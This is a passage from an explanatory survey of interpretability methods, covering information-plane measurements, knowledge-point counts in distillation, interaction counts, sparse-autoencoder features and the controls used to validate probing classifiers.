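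It therefore holds for the random weights a network starts with. Before training, each layer already contains all 12 bits of information about the input. Since the input determines the label, each layer also contains all the information about the label. On the true information plane, the layers of such a network are all at the same point and stay there throughout training.

The movement in the 2017 plots must then come from the binning. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller bins, and the curves flattened near 12 bits. Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's number format allows and found that most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. In their tanh network, only the smallest and latest layers lost information, near the end of training, when activations came so close to −1 or 1 that different values were rounded to the same number. In another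 test, they spaced the bin edges evenly over tanh's inputs instead of its outputs, which made the output bins narrower near −1 and 1. Most layers then showed no compression.

Adding imaginary noise to the activations, instead of binning them, also gives a finite value. For a unit that multiplies a standard normal input by w, with noise of variance σ², it is

I(X;T) = ½ log2(1 + w²/σ²).

Saxe and colleagues' version leaves out the ½, which doesn't affect their argument. A network that multiplies its input by 3 and then by 1 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 3, so the two perform identically on any data. But with σ² = 1, the hidden unit carries 1.66 bits of information about the input in the first network and 0.5 bits in the second.

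Since the bins or noise exist only in the analysis, each layer receives the exact activations of the layer before. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to the binned values, so a later layer can appear to contain more information than an earlier one. In the journal version of their paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) conclude that the paths on the information plane largely reflect the assumptions used to obtain a finite number, and that better estimators alone can't solve this.

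### Networks that discard nothing

Some networks keep all the information by design. An invertible layer can split its input into two halves, a and b, and output b together with a + F(b), where F is any function the network learns. If a = 5, b = 2 and F squares its input, the output is 2 and 9. Squaring the 2 and subtracting the result from 9 recovers the 5.

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Arnold Smeulders and Edouard Oyallon stacked many such layers in *i-RevNet* (2018). Their network classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as comparable ordinary networks, although it discarded no information before the final step, which converts the representation into label scores. A network can evidently recognise what is in a photograph without losing information about it in its hidden layers.

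What such layers change is how easily a simple reader can use the information. Suppose the input is a whole number from 0 to 7, and the label is "high" for 4 and above. A table then replaces each number with another:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | low | low | low | low | high | high | high | high |
| Scrambled | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

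No two inputs share a scrambled number, so the scrambled version still has 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label. A reader that can only compare a number with a threshold gets all eight labels right on the original numbers. After scrambling, the high inputs have the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the best threshold gets five labels right, one more than guessing would on average.

A network that learned to undo this scrambling would have learned something useful, but the mutual information would not change. Usable information was a later attempt to fix this problem by limiting what the reader can compute.

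### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues built networks in which each hidden unit adds a small random number to its output, both in training and in use, and passes on the noisy result. Differences smaller than the noise no longer reach the next layer, so the mutual information is finite and describes what the later layers receive. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made 50 errors on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised this to 51, and 0.5 raised it to 2,200.

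Even then, the information is hard to estimate, because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. In one small experiment, keeping the error within about 10% of the plotted range required, in theory, 4 billion samples. The experiment used 4 million, after a check showed that more samples didn't change the estimate.

In one of their examples, a single noisy tanh unit receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to separate 3 from the rest. If the four activations are far apart compared with the noise, the unit's output carries 2 bits of information about the input. Training can compress this information by pushing the first three activations so close together that the noise makes them indistinguishable. That leaves two distinguishable groups, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and 0.81 bits.

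In larger noisy networks, information about the input fell in some runs and not in others, but it always tracked how tightly the representations clustered. Inputs with the same label also clustered in networks without noise, and the binned measure tracked that clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore observed a real change during training, although the networks were not losing information. Clustering does not guarantee good performance on new data, and Goldfeld and colleagues report further evidence that compression may not cause such performance.

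### Later measurements

Defenders of the bottleneck theory replied that fixed bins work badly for some activation functions. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adapt to the activations and found compression even with activation functions that don't level off as tanh does. The amount of compression varied a lot with the activation function and the random starting weights, and it increased with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. But compression was associated with better performance on new data only in the last layer, whereas the original theory claimed this for all layers.

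*Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids estimation by studying quantised networks, which round each activation to one of a limited number of values, so the mutual information is finite and can be computed exactly. The output layer showed both fitting and compression. Among the hidden layers, the last one compressed if the network used tanh, and none did if it used ReLU. Networks with many units per layer lost no information, even with coarse rounding, because the possible combinations of values far outnumbered the inputs. Ten units with 16 possible values each have about a trillion combinations, and most networks in practical use are much wider.

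Results for larger image classifiers have also varied with the method. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights. It also cites an earlier estimator that could not handle networks of that size, and a review by Geiger, who concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affects the outcome. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) revisits Saxe and colleagues' experiments with a reformulated bottleneck and reports compression for five activation functions. This doesn't validate the original measurements, because it measures a new quantity.

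The theoretical claim has also become more modest. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that limiting unnecessary information in hidden layers is one way to limit errors on new data. The paper states that doing so is not necessary, which is compatible with the invertible networks.

### Language models on the information plane

Researchers still apply these measures to language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) follows three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, through their initial training. The models' representations first expanded and then compressed, moving towards the best trade-off that the bottleneck theory allows. A few very common words and phrases make up much of any text and could have produced these two phases. The phases remained when the calculation gave every pattern equal weight, which rules out that explanation, although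 the result is no longer a true mutual information. The check doesn't address the choice of bins or noise.

*FlowNIB* (2025) compares models such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word, with models such as GPT, which use only the text before it. It introduces a new estimator, partly because existing ones were too slow to follow a language model through training. The models that use both sides had higher values on the information plane, and the paper gives this as a reason for their better results on language-understanding tasks. This explanation calls for caution because, as Saxe and colleagues' two-weight example shows, networks that compute the same function can have different values.

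Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, use mutual information in a more limited way, to study how far ahead a language model prepares its text. They trained a separate network to summarise a block of activations as one code from a fixed list, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. If the code for the activations before an answer has high mutual information with the code for a later part of the answer, the model had probably prepared some of that part in advance.

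The shared information extended further ahead when a task required it, but in text with mostly local rules it was concentrated near the next token. The activations also retained information about correct continuations that the models didn't write.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret only differences between measurements made in the same setting. A list of 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits, however much information the activations contain, and a longer list would raise that limit. The summarising network also discards detail, so the number of bits two codes share differs from the number the original activations share.

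## Can the pieces of knowledge in a network be counted?

Mutual information gives one total for a layer and doesn't show which parts of a photograph the layer has kept. In 2020, a group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University began to divide the input into pieces small enough to count. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li, who invented the facts for their networks to learn, Zhang's group had no list of what there was to learn, so it had to define a piece of knowledge by how the network responds to changes in its input.

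### Pixels that tolerate little noise

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, start with a photograph and the representation that a layer produces for it. They add random noise to every pixel and increase it as far as they can while the representation stays almost the same. A patch of sky can usually take a lot of noise, but a bird's head may take very little. If the noise on pixel i has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_i, its entropy is

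H_i = log σ_i + ½ log(2πe).

A high entropy means that the layer has discarded most of the information about that pixel. Cheng and colleagues count a pixel as a "visual concept" if H̄ − H_i > b, where H̄ is the average entropy of the background and b is a threshold. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, calls these pixels knowledge points. Both papers divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid and treat each cell as one pixel, so a photograph can have at most 256 points.

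The constant ½ log(2πe) cancels in the subtraction, so only the ratio between noise levels matters. With natural logarithms and the usual setting of b = 0.2, a cell counts as a knowledge point if it tolerates at least 18% less noise than a typical background cell. A layer that tolerated half as much noise everywhere would hold more information about the photograph but have the same number of knowledge points.

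The measure avoids the problem in Saxe and colleagues' two-weight example, where rescaling the layers changed the measured information. Zhang and colleagues divide the squared change in the representation by the squared change that a small, fixed amount of input noise causes. If a layer's activations become four times as large, both squared changes grow sixteenfold and the ratio stays the same.

### Learning by imitation

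Cheng and colleagues used the count to study knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the representations of a trained "teacher". Students often do better than baseline networks that learn from the labels alone, and the group proposed three hypotheses to explain why.

1. The student has more knowledge points on the object and fewer in the background. This raises λ, the average share of points that lie on the object.
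2. The student learns its points sooner, and at about the same time for different photographs. To test this, they measured how far the weights had moved, relative to their starting size, when a photograph's count of object points peaked.
3. The student takes fewer detours. The measure is ρ, the number of object points at the end of training divided by the number of cells that were points at any stage. A network that tried 60 cells and kept 30 has ρ = 0.5.

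The experiments covered seven image classifiers, from AlexNet, an early design with few layers, to ResNet-152. The datasets contained images of birds, land mammals and everyday objects. The student, teacher and baseline always had the same architecture. The student's layers up to the chosen one learned only from the teacher, and the remaining layers then learned from the labels. The table compares students and baselines at one layer after training on 200 bird species.

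| Network | Trained by | Points on the bird | Points in the background | λ | Average weight movement | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | imitation | 43.8 | 8.7 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| VGG-16 | labels alone | 22.5 | 11.3 | 0.68 | 2.38 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-152 | imitation | 44.8 | 12.1 | 0.79 | 26.35 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-152 | labels alone | 45.6 | 10.7 | 0.81 | 36.92 | 0.54 |

VGG-16 fits all three hypotheses. ResNet-152 fits only the second, and its students had slightly fewer points on the bird than the baseline in all three layers tested. Cheng and colleagues say the exceptions to the second and third hypotheses occurred because AlexNet and VGG-11 have few layers. That can't explain ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. In one layer's test, its student's weights moved 927 times their starting size before the count peaked, compared with 111 times for the baseline.

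The students in the main experiment also had an indirect advantage, because their teachers had first trained on ImageNet, while the baselines saw only the smaller dataset. In a separate test with a VGG-16 teacher that had not trained on ImageNet, the student had 29.6 points on the bird at the same layer. It led the baseline by 7 points, compared with 21 in the main experiment. On mammals the student had 36.0 points and the baseline 36.5. Much of the larger lead may have come from the teachers' extra photographs.

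Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to text and three-dimensional shapes. When the language model BERT learned by imitation to answer questions, it had 8.5 knowledge points on relevant words, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. For one network that processed three-dimensional shapes, the version trained by imitation had fewer object points than the baseline in the second fully connected layer, 54 compared with 119.

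All four students that imitated only a teacher's ten final outputs also had fewer object points than the baselines. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ten numbers convey little about a teacher's detailed features and mainly steer the student towards easy examples. They therefore limit their explanation to students that imitate larger representations.

### What the count assumes

The number of points depends heavily on the researchers' settings. For the VGG-16 student in the table, the count falls from 54.5 to 34.7 as b rises from 0.15 to 0.25. It is 10.1 with an 8 × 8 grid and 82.7 with a 28 × 28 grid. The student's count was higher than the baseline's at every setting, so the comparison is more reliable than either count.

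The pixel entropies can be added up because the noise on each pixel is independent of the noise on the others. But this independence can make a layer appear to keep more information than it does. Suppose a layer responds only to the sum of two neighbouring pixels. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the layer's response, so the layer has lost the difference between them. Independent noise can't coordinate the two changes in this way, so both pixels will seem well preserved.

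Zhang and colleagues also assume a Lipschitz bound, meaning the network's output changes by at most κ times the change in the representation. They use this assumption to justify treating all the noisy photographs as the same object to the network. But κ can differ between networks. If it is 1 for a student and 10 for a baseline, the same change in the representation could alter the baseline's output ten times as much.

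The concepts don't have to be named, but someone has to mark where the object is. For the mammals, Cheng and colleagues used rectangles around the animals, so grass in the corner of a rectangle counted as part of the animal. For text, Zhang and colleagues marked the relevant words themselves.

In *Multi-level Knowledge Distillation via Knowledge Alignment and Correlation*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2020) avoid such labels by comparing each pixel's entropy with the average for the whole image. Some pixels nearly always fall below the average, even in an untrained network, so their number means little on its own. The researchers therefore check whether the same pixels fall below the average in two altered versions of a photograph. For one student network, the overlap was 0.28 after standard distillation and 0.75 after their method. They also warn that a network with more concepts may simply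 be overfitting.

A more basic difficulty is that knowledge points can't be added up into a total for the network, because each one is a place in a photograph. A bird's head that covers five cells can count five times, while the same head may count once if the bird is further away. A network that recognises a thousand species could have the same 40 points per photograph as one that recognises ten. The points do show where a layer is sensitive, and Zhang and colleagues found that networks with a higher λ tended to classify more accurately.

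### Regions that distinguish classes

A layer can be sensitive to a region that doesn't help it distinguish classes. Li, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs*, therefore redefined a point. In the image classifiers they studied, a layer produces a grid of vectors, each of which mainly describes one region. They learned a linear map that reduces each vector to three numbers. The direction of the resulting vector indicates which class the region suggests, and its length indicates how strongly.

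From this they calculated a probability for each of ten classes. A region is a knowledge point if its most probable class has a probability above 0.4, and a reliable one if that class is correct. A patch of dog fur with a probability of 0.5 for "cat" is an unreliable knowledge point, so the total number of knowledge points includes mistakes.

In VGG-16, later layers had a higher proportion of reliable points. Students had fewer reliable points than their teacher, especially when they had imitated a more distant layer. The first hypothesis is about students and baselines, so this result doesn't contradict it. Li and colleagues reported no comparison with baselines here. They chose ten classes to keep their plots readable, and a different choice could change the count.

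### Interactions between inputs

Both kinds of knowledge point treat regions separately, although the effect of a word or an image part often depends on what accompanies it. The group's later work measures such combinations with the Harsanyi dividend, which John Harsanyi introduced in game theory in 1963. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define the interaction of a set S of inputs as

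I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × u(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and u(T) is the network's output when only the inputs in T are visible, minus its output when all inputs are masked. For a classifier, the output is the logarithm of the odds it assigns to the correct class.

Suppose that a network judges whether a two-word review, "not bad", is positive. The outputs in this example are invented.

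| Visible words | Output | u | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| "not bad" | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The last interaction is 1.5 − (−0.5) − (−2.0) = 4.0. Each word alone makes the review look negative, and the pair adds 4.0 beyond what the words contribute separately. Adding the three interactions to the fully masked output gives 0.2 − 0.5 − 2.0 + 4.0 = 1.7, the output for the whole review.

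This sum matches the network's output for every masked version of any input, even if the network is untrained, because n input variables have 2^n masked versions and the formula defines one interaction for each. The match alone is therefore no evidence that a network contains distinct pieces of knowledge. The group's argument depends on sparsity, meaning that nearly all the interactions are close to zero.

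Ren and colleagues tested this on three language models with 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each, which gives 1,024 possible subsets per sentence. On average, only 29 to 51 interactions per sentence were more than 5% as strong as the strongest one. Hundreds of weak interactions could together have a large effect, but most were close to zero in the image, shape and table classifiers they also examined. Because the threshold is relative, one very strong interaction can raise it and lower the count.

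They also proved that interactions must be sparse if three conditions hold: interactions above a certain size have no effect, the average output rises as more inputs become visible, and masking inputs doesn't reduce that output too sharply. The second condition held for 85–90% of the sentences. The proof gives a much weaker limit if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel out.

Some simple rules break these conditions. Suppose a network recognises sky by raising its output by 1 whenever at least one of ten patches is blue. Every non-empty set of patches then gets an interaction of 1 or −1, so this single rule counts as 1,023 interactions. The group later added a second type of interaction for "or" rules, as in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024). With that type, the rule would count as one interaction. The number of pieces therefore depends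 on which types of interaction the researchers allow.

The count also depends on how Ren and colleagues mask an input, which they do by replacing it with a chosen baseline value, such as a neutral word. In the example, suppose that a different replacement for "not" lowers the output for "bad" alone from −1.8 to −2.8 and changes nothing else. The interaction of "bad" becomes −3.0 and that of the pair becomes 5.0, although the network and the review are the same. Members of the group have used sparsity to choose baseline values for a related measure. If they counted interactions using baselines chosen that way, the count would be low partly because the baselines were selected for sparsity.

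### Are interactions concepts?

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) argues that interactions between parts of an input are concepts the network encodes, because a few of them account for its output on that input. The paper also reports that inputs of the same class tend to share strong interactions, and that different networks often have the same strong interactions. A classifier of three-dimensional shapes, for example, usually treated the light and front wheel of a motorbike together as evidence for "motorbike".

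The same classifier usually treated the front wheel, back frame and middle frame together as evidence against it, a combination that is harder to recognise as a concept. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) calls interactions a "simplified definition" of concepts and acknowledges that no theory guarantees they match human concepts. Ren and colleagues set aside the cognitive question, and they list distinguishing memorisation from reasoning among the problems not yet solved using interactions.

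Even if each interaction were a concept, counting 30 or 50 per sentence would not give the number of concepts in the whole network. Ren and colleagues argue that sentences must share interactions, because the total would otherwise be enormous. But their proof limits only the number of interactions for each input, so it does not rule out an enormous total.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

To list what a layer represents across many inputs, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, on the layer's activations. It turns the activations for each input into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Each position in the list has a fixed direction, and the rebuilt activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the number at its position. Training penalises both rebuilding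 errors and nonzero numbers. Researchers call the positions features and label them by looking at the texts that activate them, such as passages about one city. They also choose the length of the list, known as the dictionary size.

A larger dictionary can divide the same information into more features. Suppose a layer represents objects in three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, and each object activates two of them, such as "red" and "circle". An autoencoder with room for nine can give each combination its own feature, so a red circle activates only one. The penalty on active features is therefore lower with nine features than with six, although the layer hasn't changed.

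Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) observed such splitting in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they applied dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. Many features in the larger dictionaries never became active in a large sample of text. Excluding these leaves about 1, 2.7 and 12 million features, so the count was still rising with dictionary size.

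Splitting is only one reason for the growth. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller dictionary had missed, while others were more specific versions of features it already had. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the features, and it broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". The number of features counted therefore depends on how finely researchers choose to divide them.

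Two dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared.

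## What does the accuracy of a probing classifier show?

Researchers choose a property, such as a word's part of speech, before training a probing classifier, whereas they learn which features a sparse autoencoder contains only after training it. The classifier is a small model trained to predict the property from a layer's representation. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from that representation, but researchers need more evidence to conclude that the network has learned it.

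### How to probe a network

To probe a language model for parts of speech, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the experiment changes its weights.
2. Run it on sentences in which someone has already marked each word as a noun, verb and so on, and record each word's representation at one layer.
3. Train a probe to predict the tags from the representations.
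4. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen.
5. Train a new probe for each of the other layers and compare the results.

The most common choice is a linear probe, which computes

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b).

Here h is the representation, and W and b hold one row of weights and one constant for each label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations in h, plus the label's constant.

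Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, chose linear probes because the last layer of an image classifier is also linear. The earlier layers have to turn the image into something that a linear classifier can sort, and a linear probe measures how far each layer has got. Training a linear probe also can't get stuck on a solution worse than the best one, so the result doesn't depend on the starting weights.

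Probes of ResNet-50, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, had an error rate of 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks and 31% after the last. The error rate rose only once along the way, by one percentage point. By the data-processing inequality, later blocks cannot contain more information about a photograph's category than earlier ones, so the falling error reflects information becoming easier for the probes to use.

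### Three ways to get a high score

A probe can be accurate because the representation makes the property easy to read, because the probe itself has learned the task from the labelled examples, or because it relies on something else that is correlated with the property in the data. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that relies on word identity. If "table" is a noun in nearly all the sentences, a probe that can recognise the word can predict its category without any representation of nouns.

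In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task. If "run" is given the adjective tag, for example, it keeps that tag both in "they run", where it is a verb, and in "a long run", where it is a noun. Grammar cannot predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

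They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 on the random tags. A selectivity of 4.5 means that the probe could memorise words so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of grammar in the representation. It doesn't mean that only 4.5 points of that accuracy are genuine. Dropout, which researchers often used to restrain their probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised it with almost no loss of accuracy.

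Control tasks also have a weakness, because accuracy on them depends on the representation as well as on the probe. A representation that identifies each word clearly makes it easy to look up the word's random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. Its method, which reads out properties by prompting the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier, got 74.5% of random tags right. That result would make the method less selective than the probes it was meant to improve on, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

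The right control also depends on what a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching an internal state into another run of a model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

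### Networks that have learned nothing

Another check is to probe a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio did this with a small network for handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, a linear probe on the raw pixels misclassified 8% of new digits, and probes on the network's random layers misclassified 2%. Random transformations can make images easier to classify even when the layers have learned nothing.

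Hewitt and Liang made a similar comparison for language. They kept ELMo's vectors for individual words but passed them through an untrained network instead of ELMo's trained layers. A linear probe got 96.3% of the real tags right on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone suggests almost no benefit from training. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer. Word identity was harder to read from the second layer, so the probe had to get more of its accuracy from something that training had added. Selectivity also changes the comparison between ELMo's own layers, because the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity.

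*Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the Pythia language models develop during training, shows why a probe's score on an untrained model matters. A probe for comparisons between two numbers already scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the models were trained. The test questions used new pairs of numbers, but each number also occurred in the probe's training data. The probe could therefore learn a value for "37" and another for "52" and compare them itself, using the model only to tell the two tokens apart.

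*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) separates two sources of a probe's accuracy. It first randomises the layers that combine words, then the vectors for individual words as well. A drop in accuracy at the first step suggests that the probe was using what the layers had learned about context, and a further drop at the second suggests that it was also using information in the word vectors.

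### Examples of a new kind

Controls that use random labels or random weights cannot rule out that a probe relies on a shortcut the trained network represents. If every harmful request in a dataset contains an alarming word, for example, a probe for harmful requests could score perfectly by detecting alarming words. To expose this, researchers need harmful requests without alarming words, or harmless requests with them.

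Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. Its safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", share alarming words with its unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos tested the probes on types of prompt that were not in their training data. Tsatsos also trained a classifier that used only the prompt's text, and compared the two by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

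On prompts from other sources, the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. Their output depended on more than keywords, but it depended partly on whether a request sounded harmful.

The same experiment shows that a probe's accuracy can stay stable while the representation changes. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to models that developers had made by training the original model further. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027.

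### When a probe fails

Low accuracy is ambiguous too. Suppose a representation contains two activations, each 0 or 1, and the probe must predict whether they differ. The activations fully determine the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, because no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). A probe with a small hidden layer can get all four right.

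Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this when they trained probes on ELMo's representations to predict which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. Even with settings chosen for high selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers got 92.8% right, compared with 91.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

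A probe's failure is more informative if a stronger probe also fails. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports one test in which a linear probe scored only 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525. A failure is also more informative if the same probe succeeds elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li's probe failed to predict employers from names when the network was trained on one biography per person but succeeded when it was trained on several, so the failure was probably not due to an inadequate probe.

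### Linear probes or more powerful ones?

Researchers favour linear probes partly because they distrust more powerful ones. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that, with enough training data, a powerful probe can memorise almost any task, whatever network it is attached to. A powerful probe can also combine separate pieces of information into a property that the representation doesn't contain as such. For example, Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe often mislabelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them. Their linear probe made this mistake much less often.

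*Pareto Probing* (2020) explains why choosing the most accurate probe would be pointless. Under a weak assumption, the representations of the words in a sentence contain as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would only confirm this for any network that satisfies the assumption.

The main objection to linear probes is that later layers aren't linear. Neuroscientists often use linear readouts to imitate what one brain region could extract from another. But *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that most transformations between the layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a linear probe may miss information that the next layer can easily use. Some researchers therefore prefer probes that resemble the network's own layers.

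Which probe to use depends on the question. To check whether a speech model's representations reveal the speaker's identity, researchers should use the strongest probe available, because an attacker would. A linear probe makes sense for studying how a network prepares information for its last layer. For questions in between, a single accuracy isn't enough, so researchers can plot accuracy against the probe's complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* combines accuracy and complexity into a single measure, in bits.

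### Is a linear probe evidence of a linear representation?

When a linear probe succeeds, researchers often infer that the network represents the property as a direction, one of the main axes along which its representations vary. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested this inference on image models. They worked mostly with pictures generated from known factors, such as the positions of the objects. A representation f(x) is what they call a linear world model of the factors z if

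f(x) = Wz + μ + ε,

where μ is a constant and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the factors and has much less variance than Wz. In other words, the factors must account for most of the variation in the representation.

A successful probe doesn't establish this. Kutluozen and colleagues use a classical result about random features to show that a linear probe can recover any sufficiently smooth factor to any desired accuracy if there are enough such features. They propose three further tests.

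The first reverses the probe and predicts the representation from the factors. R², the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for, measures accuracy in both directions. Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated activations of equal variance. Two are an object's coordinates, and the other 98 are unrelated to the object. A probe recovers the coordinates perfectly, so the forward R² is 1, but the coordinates account for only two of the 100 activations, so the reverse R² is 0.02.

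The second test checks whether the directions in which the representation varies most are linear functions of the factors. The third trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another. These tests can rule out a linear world model if the scores are low, but they can't prove that one exists.

They first tried the tests in a simulation with two factors, the coordinates of a point in a square. A fixed random transformation scrambled the coordinates into 256 numbers, which a small network then processed. When the network was 1,024 units wide, probes recovered the coordinates perfectly from all three versions of it, one random and two trained. The reverse R² differed clearly among the three. The other two tests also gave the random network lower scores, but they barely distinguished the two trained versions.

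| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Simulation, trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Simulation, trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DINOv3, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 |

Weight decay caused the difference between the two trained versions, probably because reading a coordinate from a low-variance direction requires large weights. Penalising large weights pushes the coordinates into directions with more variance.

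The last two rows concern DINOv3, a widely used image model, and 20,000 drawings of four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style. The factors were the 12 coordinates of the people and animals. Training clearly matters here, since it raised the reverse R² about eightfold. But the 12 coordinates still accounted for less than a fifth of the variance. No 12 factors could account for all of it, and the coordinates accounted for 31% of what the best possible 12 could. An initial comparison put the random network's forward R² at only 0.33, because it used the same regularisation for both networks, which put the random one at a disadvantage.

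For the third test, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one style and tested them on the other. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. The trained network still scored higher, so its directions for position aren't specific to one style. The result was less clear for CLIP, another image model, because probes on its random version transferred almost as well as probes on the trained one.

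On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, trained models again came much closer to the upper limit than random ones, at 28–36% compared with 7–11%. But pictures of one simple object against a plain background gave confusing results. On one such dataset, the random DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.67 and the trained one 0.11. The raw pixels scored even higher, at 0.84, because a few simple factors determined most of the variation between pictures. Describing the same factors with different numbers put the trained network ahead.

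Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that trained image models fall between a linear world model and a rich collection of features that only permits a linear readout. Their definition is strict, and they don't expect general-purpose models to meet it. In a model that also represents colours, textures and lighting, 12 coordinates will account for less of the variance. Larger DINOv3 models predicted the positions better than smaller ones, even though the positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance. A low reverse R² therefore shows only that information about positions makes up a small part of a model's representation, not that the information is missing.

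### New combinations of familiar concepts

A linear probe can also fail to detect a concept that the network represents as a direction. This can happen when a layer represents more concepts than it has activations. Researchers call this crowding superposition, and Smith and colleagues used it to explain weak recall.

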